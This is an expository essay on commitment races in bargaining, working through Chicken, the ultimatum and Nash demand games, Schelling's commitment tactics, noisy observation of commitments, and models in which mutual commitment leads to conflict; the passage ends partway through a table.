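# Commitment races in bargaining: why agents rush to bind themselves, and when it harms everyone

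## Bargaining games and what it means to commit

In a commitment race, each side in a negotiation gains by committing before it learns of the other's commitment, so both commit earlier than is good for them jointly. The standard example comes from Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road and each wants the other to swerve. If neither swerves, they crash. Suppose one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. He now knows that she can't swerve, so he does, because he would rather lose face than die.

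Game theorists have studied moves like hers since the 1950s. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up freedom of choice. Since 2019 there has been a related debate about what happens among agents that can rewrite themselves and read one another. Most of the arguments on either side require only a little game theory, namely Chicken and two games about dividing a sum.

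### Chicken in numbers

Call the drivers Ann and Ben. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each driver wants each outcome. Making the other driver yield is worth 4, a draw 3, yielding 1 and a crash 0.

A best responder takes the other side's behaviour as fixed and picks the response with the highest payoff. If Ben is sure to go straight, a best-responding Ann swerves, because she gets 1 instead of 0. If Ben is sure to swerve, she goes straight and gets 4 instead of 3. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Chicken has two "pure" equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, Ann goes straight and Ben swerves,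 and in the other they swap roles. The other two outcomes are not equilibria. If both swerve, either driver could get 4 instead of 3 by going straight, and if both go straight, either could get 1 instead of 0 by swerving.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Let *q* be the chance that Ben goes straight. Ann then expects 4(1 − *q*) from going straight and *q* + 3(1 − *q*) from swerving. She is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires *q* = 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. So each driver goes straight half the time and expects 2, and they crash one time in four. This is the only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy, but each expects less than the 3 they would get if both swerved.

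A payoff of 0 is mild for a car crash and better suits a lost sale, where the parties walk away with nothing. If a crash instead gave each driver a payoff of −98, then by the same calculation each would go straight only one time in a hundred. They would crash once in ten thousand meetings, and each would expect a payoff of 2.98. The severity of the worst outcome considerably affects how often players risk it, at least when they choose freely at the last moment.

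Ann and Ben cannot tell from the table which pure equilibrium to play, because the game is symmetric and each prefers a different one. If Ann throws out her steering wheel, she deletes the row in which she swerves. Ben then gets 1 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves and Ann gets 4. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a teaching chapter on game theory, calls this a strategic move, meaning an action that turns a one-stage game into a two-stage game, where the first stage changes what the players can do in the second.

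### Dividing a pie of 10

Drivers in Chicken can only choose whether to yield, but bargainers usually have to settle how much each gets. The simplest model of that is the ultimatum game, which *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) describes as follows. A proposer suggests how to divide a whole pie, here 10, between himself and a responder. If she accepts, both receive their shares. If she rejects, each gets a disagreement payoff, which is whatever that player has when there is no deal. In the basic game, that is 0 for both.

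Suppose shares come in whole units and both players care only about their own share. The responder accepts an offer of 1 because she would get 0 by refusing. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 and keeps 9. He might even offer 0, which leaves her indifferent. A better disagreement payoff helps her directly. If she could get 2 elsewhere, she would turn down an offer of 1, and the proposer would have to offer 3 to be sure of a deal, because an offer of 2 would leave her indifferent.

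Yet the division 9 and 1 is only one of many Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below 4, and the proposer offers exactly 4. He cannot gain by offering less, because he would get 0 instead of 6, or by offering more, because he would keep less. She does best to accept his offer. Güth and Kocher show that a plan of this form can support any division of the pie. Its weakness is that she never has to carry out her threat, and doing so would hurt her, since rejecting an offer of 3 would leave her with 0 instead of 3. Reinhard Selten's stricter standard, subgame perfection, requires a plan to be a best response at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Under that standard, the responder gets at most the smallest unit.

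People who play the game for money behave differently. Güth and Kocher report that proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the pie on average, that responders almost always accept such offers, and that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent. They conclude that responders care about how their share compares with the proposer's, not only about their own money. So a responder who rejects 1 out of 10 may still be choosing what she likes best, even though accepting would earn her more money.

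In the Nash demand game, Ann and Ben each name a share at the same time. If their demands add up to 10 or less, each gets what they asked for. If the demands add up to more than 10, both get 0. The game comes from John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), which models negotiation as a game in which each player chooses separately.

Every pair of demands that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium. Suppose Ann demands *x* and Ben demands 10 − *x*. If Ann asks for more, the demands exceed 10 and she gets 0, and if she asks for less, she gets less. The same goes for Ben. In whole units, that makes eleven equilibria, from 10 and 0 through 5 and 5 to 0 and 10. There is also a wasteful equilibrium in which both demand all 10. Both get 0, and neither can do better by changing only their own demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing.

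Commitment lets a player exploit this multiplicity. Ann prefers the equilibrium at 7 and 3 to the one at 5 and 5, but she can't secure it just by reasoning about what Ben will accept, since he can reason equally well towards 3 and 7. If she can instead fix her demand at 7 and show Ben that she has, his best response is to ask for 3, as if he were the responder in an ultimatum game. If she had fixed it at 9, his best response would be to ask for 1.

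Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked which deal two highly rational people would agree on if they were equal in bargaining skill and each knew the other's preferences in full. He set some conditions on the answer. The bargainers do not settle for a deal when another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. And if they would pick some deal from a long list, they would still pick it from a shorter list that includes it. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions and gives the same deal whatever units measure each person's utility. Under this rule, called the Nash bargaining solution, the bargainers choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs.

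With a pie of 10 and nothing for either side if talks fail, the solution is 5 and 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, while 7 and 3 gives only 21. If Ann can get 2 elsewhere, her gain from a share *x* is *x* − 2, and the product is largest at 6 and 4, where each side gains 4 and the product is 16. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a few objects that they value differently. In the solution, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack 5 on his, for a product of 60. The 12 and the 5 can't be meaningfully compared, because each man's scale is arbitrary. When money can serve as the common scale, Nash's rule gives both the same profit.

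In 1953 Nash gave one reason to think real bargainers might reach that point. If the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, the equilibrium payoffs of the demand game approach those of his solution as the uncertainty shrinks. This result applies to players who can still adjust their demands, but the solution is also a useful benchmark for players who cannot. For example, a bargainer who successfully commits to 7 out of 10 gets 2 more than the Nash solution would give her.

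### Commitment and credibility

A commitment is a step that removes an agent's later option to back down, or makes that option costly. Discarding the wheel removes the option. Ann could instead make it costly by signing a contract to pay a forfeit whenever she swerves. With a forfeit of 2, swerving gives her 1 instead of 3 if Ben swerves, and −1 instead of 1 if he goes straight. Going straight gives her 4 or 0 in those cases, so it is better in both, and the contract commits her to going straight just as discarding the wheel would. A forfeit of one half would be too small, because if Ben went straight, she would still get one half by swerving and 0 by crashing. The amount Ann loses by backing down is her revoking cost, and here it has to exceed 1, the difference to her between yielding and crashing.

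Ben also has to know about the commitment. For a commitment to work, *Strategic moves and commitment* requires that the other player can observe it and that the player who made it cannot reverse it. If Ann has a spare wheel under the seat, the game has not changed. If she has thrown away her only wheel but Ben did not see, she has gained nothing. Suppose he still chooses at random with equal odds. Ann gets 4 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 2, which is what she could expect before she threw the wheel away. But the chance of a crash has doubled to one half, and Ben's expected payoff has fallen from 2 to one half.

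An announced course of action is credible when the other side has reason to believe that the agent would carry it out. The chapter's example is a customer who threatens to complain if a company serves her badly. After bad service, her payoff is −1 if she complains and 1 if she keeps quiet, so she keeps quiet. The company can predict this, and because it gets 1 from good service and 2 from bad service, it serves her badly whether or not she makes the threat. A commitment would make her threat credible only if it lowered her payoff from keeping quiet by more than 2.

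### Threats and promises

Ann's missing wheel is an unconditional commitment, because she goes straight whatever Ben does. Threats and promises are conditional commitments, in which an agent's response depends on what the other side does.

The responder in the ultimatum game shows why the difference matters. Binding herself to one fixed answer doesn't help her. If she must accept every offer, she gets next to nothing, and if she must reject every offer, she gets 0. She does better with a rule that depends on the offer, such as "I reject anything below 4". If the proposer believes it, he offers her 4, because he then keeps 6 and would get 0 if he offered less. This rule is a threat, and it needs some commitment behind it because she would rather not carry it out. Rejecting an offer of 3, for example, would lose her 3 and him 7. Schelling distinguishes such a threat from a statement by someone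 who says he will fight if attacked and would in fact want to. That person is only informing the other side of his incentives.

A threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship*, which analyses the Cuban missile crisis, treats a threat as a response rule that hurts both sides if carried out, and says a player can scale down one that is too large by leaving its execution to chance. Suppose the responder commits to rejecting any offer below 4 with probability *p* and accepting it otherwise. A proposer who offers 1 then expects 9(1 − *p*), compared with a certain 6 if he offers 4, so any *p* above one third makes him offer 4. Threats sometimes fail or are carried out by accident, and a smaller threat reduces the expected harm to both sides when that happens.

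A promise binds an agent to treat the other side better than it would later want to. In a version of Chicken where Ben moves first and Ann sees his move before making hers, Ann prefers to go straight if he swerves and swerve if he goes straight, so Ben goes straight and gets 4. If Ann only promises to swerve when Ben does, he still goes straight, since that gets him 4 and swerving gets him 3. She must also threaten to go straight if he does. Ben then chooses between 3 and 0, so he swerves and both get 3. This outcome is also the Nash bargaining solution if a crash counts as disagreement (the product of the payoffs is 3 × 3 = 9, against 4 × 1 = 4), but it is not an equilibrium when the drivers can't commit.

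Threats and promises also differ in who should be able to cancel them. Ben would happily release Ann from her threat, so, as Schelling observes, he must not have the power to do so. Her promise to Ben is for his benefit, so he can release her from it if he likes.

In most of these examples, only one side binds itself. Ann gets 4 by throwing out her steering wheel because Ben still has his. But Ben knows the same payoffs and can throw his out just as easily. What happens when both sides know that giving up options can help them?

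## The case for giving up the ability to retreat

An extra option can't hurt someone who is choosing alone, because she can ignore it, but it can hurt her a good deal in a negotiation. If the other side knows she could still back down, they have a reason to hold out until she does. Schelling, who wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", built his 1956 argument on this point.

His main example is the sale of a house for which the buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Each knows the other's limit. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, but at any such price, at least one of them would concede more if he had to, and the other knows it. Each will concede if he thinks the other won't, and hold out if he thinks the other will, so their reasoning doesn't determine a price.

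The buyer could announce that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Schelling's advice is to make the announcement true. If the buyer wants the house because it is near his business, he could move the business so that the house really is worth only $16,000 to him, but that would leave him no better off than paying the higher price. It would be better to make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away, as he would at any other price above $16,000. A seller who understands this sells at $16,000, and the buyer gains $4,000 without paying the forfeit.

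As with Ann's contract to pay if she swerves, a small forfeit would not work. Here it has to be at least as large as the $4,000 gain.

Schelling compares the tactic to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which covers accidents that one party could still have prevented after the other no longer could. A bargainer who commits puts himself in the position of a driver who can no longer stop, and leaves the other side to avoid the collision.

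He also imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, the first to make an offer with these words ends the bargaining and wins. If only some people are bound by the words, and everyone knows who they are, those people have an advantage over the rest. When one of them offers $16,000, the offer is final, but someone outside the group who demands $19,000 can still be bargained down.

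### How bargainers bind themselves

Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit, and he collected the partial substitutes they use.

One way to give up the ability to retreat is to send a delegate. A buyer's agent may have authority from a board of directors to pay at most $16,000. If the directors can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows it, the agent can't concede even if he wants to. The same applied to the American government in talks on tariffs and foreign aid. Negotiators who were free to seek the best deal they could get might end up conceding, because their partners believed that the United States would rather concede than break off the talks. If a law fixed the American position, and Congress would not meet in time to change it, the partners had to take that position as given. A delegate may also have different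 incentives from the person he acts for. An insurance company's threat to sue after an accident is more convincing than the motorist's own threat, because the company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

Another substitute is a public pledge. Union leaders who want a wage of $2, and expect an offer of $1.60, may persuade their members that management can afford $2 and that any negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. The leaders then can't accept less without losing their posts or their control of the members, and management can see this. Governments do something similar when they stir up public opinion against concessions before a conference. This works only if the audience can see both the opening demand and the final deal, so a party without its own audience may press for secret talks. A union that deals with many employers can also stake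 its reputation more convincingly than an employer who deals only with that union, because a retreat in one negotiation would weaken the union in the others. A demand is also easier to believe if it rests on a principle. Few people would expect a strike over the difference between $2.02¼ and $2.07½, but a union might well strike for a cost-of-living formula that happens to give $2.07½.

### A pledge to refuse anything below 9

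In an ultimatum game over a pie of 10, the responder can raise her share from 1 to 9 by giving up the ability to accept less than 9. Without a commitment, she gets 1 and the proposer gets 9. Now suppose she binds herself to refuse anything below 9, and the proposer sees her do this before he makes his offer. Any offer of 8 or less gets him nothing, an offer of 9 leaves him 1, and an offer of 10 leaves him 0. If he best-responds to her commitment, he offers 9.

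The pledge works under five conditions. The proposer must know about it, and the responder must be unable to withdraw it. The proposer must also still be free to choose his offer, choose whatever then pays him most, and be able to offer 9. The table shows what happens when only one condition fails.

| What goes wrong | What happens | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | He offers 9 and she accepts | 9 | 1 |
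| He does not see the pledge | He offers 1 and she has to refuse | 0 | 0 |
| She can withdraw the pledge for free | He offers 1, she withdraws and accepts | 1 | 9 |
| He has already bound himself to offer 1 | He offers 1 and she has to refuse | 0 | 0 |
| He would rather get nothing than give in | He offers less than 9 and she has to refuse | 0 | 0 |
| He can't offer more than 5 | He offers 5 or less and she has to refuse | 0 | 0 |

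In four of the five failures, she ends up with less than the 1 she would have had without the pledge.

People can usually withdraw a pledge at some cost, and that cost limits what they can demand. Suppose a responder pledges to refuse any offer below 9, but breaking her word would cost her only 3.5. She would turn down an offer of 3 but accept 4, which would leave her with 0.5. The proposer therefore offers 4, and she ends up worse off than if she had made no pledge. If she had instead pledged to refuse anything below 4, he would still have offered 4 and she would have kept all of it. To hold out for 9, she needs a revoking cost above 8.

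The other side may be able to bring that cost down. Schelling notes that the seller in the house example can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses, in which case the bet would pay him nothing. To prevent this, the buyer would need to bet with someone the seller can't easily reach, or with so many people that the seller can't afford to deal with them all. An opponent can also try to argue a commitment away. If a union has committed to a raise in line with productivity, management may show that "productivity" has several meanings and that its own offer fits one of them. Or it may replace part of the wage with fringe benefits, so that nobody can easily compare the deal with the original demand.

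A pledge also fails if the other side is already committed, so Schelling recommends that anyone who expects a threat commit first. Once he has done what the threat was meant to prevent, or bound himself to do it, the threatener can no longer change his behaviour, and committing to the threat would only make the mutual harm certain. For example, American police forces issued numbered tickets that officers could not erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer let the driver off, so the driver gained nothing by threatening him. Time locks on bank vaults protect staff in the same way. If a responder learns, before committing herself, that the proposer has bound himself to offer 1, she should stay uncommitted and take the 1.

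The proposer may also refuse to give in, even though he would earn more by doing so. Schelling mentions a seller who is so enraged by the buyer's bet that he withholds the house out of spite. Such people may be common, since a proposer who can keep only 1 out of 10 is in much the same position as the responders in Güth and Kocher's review who turned down very small shares. The proposers in that review were also generous enough that a responder who binds herself to 9 may be giving up an offer of 4 rather than 1. She then gains on average only if more than four in nine proposers give in. If they would all have offered her 1, more than one in nine would be enough.

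Finally, the proposer may be willing to give in but unable to. His own board may have capped his offer at 5, or the pie may be smaller than she thought. If he could get 2 elsewhere, he would refuse 1, and the most she could be sure of getting is 7. Schelling warns that public pledges carry this risk. If the employer in his wage example could pay no more than $1.90, the union's pledge would cause a strike that its leaders had left themselves unable to prevent.

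### When the other side might misread the commitment

A commitment must be communicated reliably to the other side, a requirement that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace to Schelling's work of 1960. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage in his model.

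The standard setting is a market with two firms that choose how much to produce. The table below uses the payoffs from *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997). The leader, which moves first, has its payoff listed first.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader produces a normal amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

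If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output than with high output. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the follower cuts back, and 1 instead of 0 if the follower produces a normal amount. The follower expects this and also produces a normal amount, so each gets 1. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the leader can produce a lot. The follower then does best to cut back, and the leader gets 2.

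Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is wrong one time in a hundred. There is then no equilibrium in which the leader always produces a lot. A follower who is sure that the leader will produce a lot treats any report of normal output as an error and keeps its own output low, so the leader can switch to normal output and get 3 instead of 2. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for both firms to produce a normal amount, which is also the outcome when neither firm moves first. A follower who is sure that the leader will produce a normal amount ignores any report of high output and produces a normal amount itself, so the leader gets 1 from normal output and 0 from high output.

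If the follower acted on every report, the leader would expect 1.98 from high output and 1.02 from normal output, so it would choose high output. The follower would then get an average of 0.99 by acting on the reports and exactly 1 by ignoring them and producing little, so it would ignore them. The leader loses its entire advantage because of this difference of 0.01.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with a visible leader, so long as the noise is small. With the payoffs above, the leader produces a lot 99 per cent of the time and a normal amount 1 per cent of the time. Because the leader sometimes produces less, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the reports. A report of normal output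 is as likely to be true as false, since the leader deviates from high output as often as reports are wrong. The follower is therefore indifferent about how to respond to such a report, and keeps its output low about 49 per cent of the time. That makes the leader indifferent between high and normal output, with an expected payoff of about 1.99.

Commitment can survive more than a tiny amount of noise. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy 2016) computes the equilibria for Bagwell's payoffs. An equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists whenever the report is right at least three times in four. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader rarely commits.

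It is less clear which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one in which the leader nearly always commits. Oechssler and Schlag instead asked where players would end up if they learned or imitated their way to an equilibrium, and their answer mostly favours Bagwell. Nearly all the learning processes they studied can settle on the outcome with no advantage for the leader, and often it is the only long-run outcome, however small the noise. In one family of models, where a finite population of players occasionally experiments at random, this holds once the population is larger than one divided by the error rate, which is 100 players when one report in a hundred is wrong. Only one process led uniquely to the leader's preferred outcome, and it required information that they considered somewhat unrealistic for players to have. (Huck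 and Müller's laboratory subjects nonetheless moved close to that outcome.)

A related problem arises if the follower can observe the leader accurately, but only at a cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small observation cost produces the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not observe the leader at all. A follower who is certain what it would see has no reason to pay to look, and a leader has no reason to stick to a costly action that nobody checks. The paper also finds that the value of commitment returns if players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that it can also survive among rational players. In his contests, the second mover chooses how much to spend on a more precise signal, and a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of moving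 first.

These results matter less for Ann's steering wheel than they might seem to. As Huck and Müller explain, the pure equilibria with noisy observation are the same as those of the game where both players move at once, provided the follower always has a single best response. The leader's high output was not part of such an equilibrium, because the leader would want to produce less once the follower had cut back. Ann, however, still wants to go straight if Ben swerves, so her favourite outcome in Chicken is an equilibrium with or without noise.

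But Ann's least favourite equilibrium survives too. If Ben is sure that Ann will swerve, he may dismiss a glimpse of her throwing away her steering wheel as a mistake and drive straight on. Perfect observation would rule this out. The responder who pledges to refuse anything below 9 has the same problem, since an offer of 9 is one of many equilibria in the ultimatum game. When observation is noisy, her pledge no longer guarantees that the proposer will offer 9.

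### Stubbornness that others can recognise

A bargainer may not need a contract or a delegate if everyone can tell that she is the kind of person who would refuse to back down. Schelling describes a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A calm negotiator may struggle to seem equally obstinate.

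Economists have studied such dispositions with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In these models, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) points out that when opponents can observe a player's preferences, the preferences in effect act as a commitment, because opponents adjust their behaviour to them.

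Suppose that most responders in the ultimatum game accept any positive offer, but a few proud ones would sincerely rather have nothing than accept less than 4. If proposers can recognise the proud responders, they offer them 4 and everyone else 1, so pride spreads. If they can't, they offer everyone 1, and the proud refuse it and get nothing. If proposers recognise a proud responder with probability *q*, she gets 4*q* on average, which is more than the 1 other responders get only if *q* is above 1/4.

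Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied the question for two-person games in general. In their model, individuals are matched at random and observe each other's preferences perfectly, not at all, or with some probability. When players can't observe preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, so hidden stubbornness brings no advantage over playing a best response. When players can observe preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, because newcomers who recognise one another and do better among themselves can invade a population whose outcome is inefficient.

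Visible stubbornness helps against people who give way, so it helps less as they become rarer. If everyone in a population visibly insists on 7 out of 10, they get nothing whenever they meet, even though they recognise each other perfectly. The population is therefore inefficient and can't be stable.

A rare but clear look at an opponent's preferences can do more to destabilise an equilibrium than frequent but vague signals of them. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player has only one best response, can become unstable even if players very rarely see their opponents' preferences, as long as they see them perfectly when they do. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that when the signals are almost uninformative, all strict equilibria remain stable however often players receive them. Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude in their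 survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that evolution favours plain material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that people with rare new preferences almost never meet each other.

The main objection is that people can fake a disposition. A responder who looks proud but would accept 1 gets offers of 4 and never has to give anything up. If enough people copy her, proposers can no longer learn anything from a proud look. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) notes that results in this literature are vulnerable to such mimics, because most models assume that players can observe preferences at least in part. In its own model, the abilities to deceive and to detect deception evolve along with preferences, so the theory has to explain how far others can read a stubborn person.

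### Refusing to learn the other side's demand

If a commitment works only when the other side knows about it, the other side can defend itself by not finding out. Schelling observes that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and that a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's family. A narrow agenda can protect negotiators in a similar way. If two countries are discussing tariffs on cheese and cars, one might threaten to raise some unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. The threat is useless if the other country's representatives have no authority to take notice of other goods.

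*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) uses a Nash demand game in which one player moves first. Ann and Ben are dividing a pie of 10 in whole units. Ann demands 9, and Ben sees her demand and asks for the remaining 1. Now suppose that before Ann makes her demand, Ben can irrevocably decide not to see it, and that she knows he has done so. Her demand can no longer influence his, so it is as if they moved simultaneously. Poulsen predicts that each will ask for 5, since this is the only pure equilibrium that treats them alike. Ben therefore gets 5 instead of 1 by refusing the information.

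This is the simplest form of counter-commitment, a commitment that protects an agent against someone else's. Ben has made sure that he can't respond to her demand, without binding himself to any particular demand of his own.

The tactic works only if Ann knows about it. If she can't tell whether Ben has chosen to look, his choice has no effect on her demand. Looking is then at least as good for him as not looking, whatever she demands, so she expects him to look and demands 9. Even when the other player could see their choice, Poulsen's subjects took a long time to learn to refuse the information. Ignorance also doesn't guarantee Ben an equal share, because the demand game has many other equilibria. If Ann demands 9 anyway while he asks for 5, they both get nothing.

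Schelling advises anyone who wants to seem obstinate or unreachable to do so before the other side commits. If someone is known to be out of town, others may not bother to threaten him. If he leaves after the other side has already committed to a threat, the threat won't reach him, and both sides will suffer the harm it was supposed to prevent.

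## The case that mutual commitment ends in conflict

In most of Schelling's examples, one side commits and the other adjusts. If Ann and Ben both throw out their steering wheels, neither can adjust, and they crash. One of them would do better to hold back, but each would rather the other did.

### When both drivers can throw out the wheel

Suppose that before a game of Chicken, Ann and Ben each get one chance to commit by throwing out their wheel. They decide at the same moment, and then each sees what the other has done. If only one of them commits, the other swerves. If neither commits, they play ordinary Chicken, which is worth *v* to each of them. (The calculation that follows is an illustration and comes from no published model.)

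| | Ben commits | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann commits | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Ann waits | 1, 4 | *v*, *v* |

Let *p* be the chance that Ben commits. Ann expects 4(1 − *p*) from committing and *p* + *v*(1 − *p*) from waiting. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires *p* = (4 − *v*)/(5 − *v*). Ben is willing to randomise only if Ann commits with the same probability, and each of them then expects 4/(5 − *v*).

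In the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, each driver's expected payoff is 2. If only Ann could commit, her payoff would rise to 4. When both drivers can commit and *v* = 2, each commits with probability 2/3, and each driver's expected payoff falls to 4/3.

Suppose the agents also have an earlier chance to commit. If neither uses it, they reach the situation just described, which is worth 4/3 to each. With *v* = 4/3, the formulas show that each agent commits at the first chance with probability 8/11 and has an expected payoff of 12/11. The table continues the calculation.

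| Chances to commit | Probability of committing at the first | Each driver expects | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 47% |
| 2 | 8/11 | 1.09 | 56% |
| 3 | 32/43 | 1.02 | 59% |
| Very many | close to 3/4 | close to 1 | close to 60% |

As the number of chances to commit grows, each driver's expected payoff falls towards 1, the payoff from yielding. A driver who never commits will almost always have to yield, because the other driver will almost certainly commit at some point, and so gets about 1. In equilibrium, never committing is as good as committing, so neither driver can expect much more than 1.

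They also commit early. With three chances, both drivers let the first one pass only about 7 per cent of the time.

Starting from a more cooperative outcome only delays the fall in payoffs. If Ann and Ben could rely on each other to swerve whenever neither had committed, *v* would be 3. One chance to commit would lower their payoffs to 2, a second would lower them to 4/3, and further chances would continue down the same list.

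A worse crash slows the decline in each driver's payoff, but the payoff still approaches 1 as the number of chances to commit grows. If a crash gives each driver −98, ordinary Chicken is worth 2.98 to each. One chance to commit lowers that only to 2.96, because each driver commits about one time in a hundred, and it takes 46 chances to bring the payoff below 2.

There are also two asymmetric equilibria, in which one driver commits at the first chance and the other waits. If Ben is sure that Ann will commit, he does best to wait and take 1, and she gets 4. They never crash, and together they get 5, compared with 8/3 in the symmetric equilibrium with one chance. So the pessimistic result depends on the drivers having no way to tell who should commit. They could rely on a convention, such as that the driver who reaches the road first commits, but then each would have a reason to set out earlier.

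### Demands made before anyone knows the cost of retreat

Ann and Ben know that a discarded wheel is gone for good, but a union leader who makes a public demand may not know how much trouble he will be in if he later accepts less. Vincent Crawford built a bargaining model around this uncertainty in 1982. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) describes his model as the first to formalise Schelling's idea of bargaining as a struggle to commit.

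*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes a model in which two players simultaneously announce demands without knowing their revoking costs, the costs of backing down. If the demands fit within the total, the players make a deal. Otherwise, each learns his own revoking cost but not the other's, and both simultaneously decide whether to back down. If both stand firm, they reach an impasse. This can happen between rational players because one with a high revoking cost may prefer no deal to backing down, and one who would back down to avoid an impasse can't be sure that he needs to.

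A simplified version shows why the players would risk conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a pie of 10. After they announce their demands, each has a probability *q* of being stuck with their demand, and otherwise can back down without penalty. Both then learn who is stuck, unlike in Crawford's model. If neither is, they take 5 each. Ben has demanded 5, so Ann could safely demand 5 too. Would she do better by demanding all 10?

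If she alone is stuck, Ben gives in and she gets 10. If he alone is stuck, she takes the 5 he has left her, and she also gets 5 if neither is stuck. If both are stuck, she gets nothing. On average, she gets 5 + 5*q* − 10*q*², which is more than 5 whenever *q* is below one half. With *q* = 0.2, she expects 5.6. With *q* = 0.8, she expects only 2.6 and does better to demand 5.

So equal demands are unstable when commitments are unlikely to hold, because an excessive demand then costs little. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports the same pattern in Crawford's own model: if a high revoking cost is improbable, every equilibrium involves some possibility of disagreement. That possibility may be small. With *q* = 0.2, two players who both demand everything are both stuck only 4 per cent of the time. (When players know their revoking costs before they make their demands,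 as in some later models, they can reach agreement.)

### Why both sides demand everything

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) found that conflict is much harder to avoid when attempting a commitment costs a little. In the model, each of two bargainers either waits or tries to bind himself to a share. An attempt costs a small amount *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the bargainer is as flexible as if he had waited, and accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves him.

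Attempts to commit can fail for reasons that neither side controls. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, give the example of a country that enters climate talks insisting that cuts should be proportional to net emissions per head. If new evidence shows that its emissions per head are higher than it thought, its negotiators have an excuse to reconsider.

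Ellingsen and Miettinen solve their game by iterated strict dominance. They eliminate any strategy that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, then repeat with the strategies that remain. Suppose again that the pie is 10 and two flexible bargainers split it equally.

Modest commitments are the first strategies to be eliminated. If Ann binds herself to 5 or less, she pays *c* and gains nothing. If Ben turns out to be flexible, she would have got 5 anyway, and if he has bound himself to some share, she could have taken the rest without binding herself.

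Ben can work this out too, so each knows that the other will only try for more than 5. If both commitments succeed, they will therefore clash. Ann's commitment can earn her something only when Ben is flexible, in which case he accepts whatever she leaves him. She should ask for all 10, because asking for 7 would cause a clash just as often and earn her 3 less whenever it worked.

The last step is to compare trying for 10 with waiting. The table does this for Ann, assuming that Ben tries for 10. It leaves out the cost of her attempt.

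| | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed, and both get 0 | 25% | 64% |
| Only Ann succeeds, and she gets 10 | 25% | 16% |
| Only Ben succeeds, and he gets 10 | 25% | 16% |
| Both fail, and they get 5 each | 25% | 4% |
| Ann's average if she tries | 3.75 | 1.80 |
| Ann's average if she waits | 2.50 | 1.00 |

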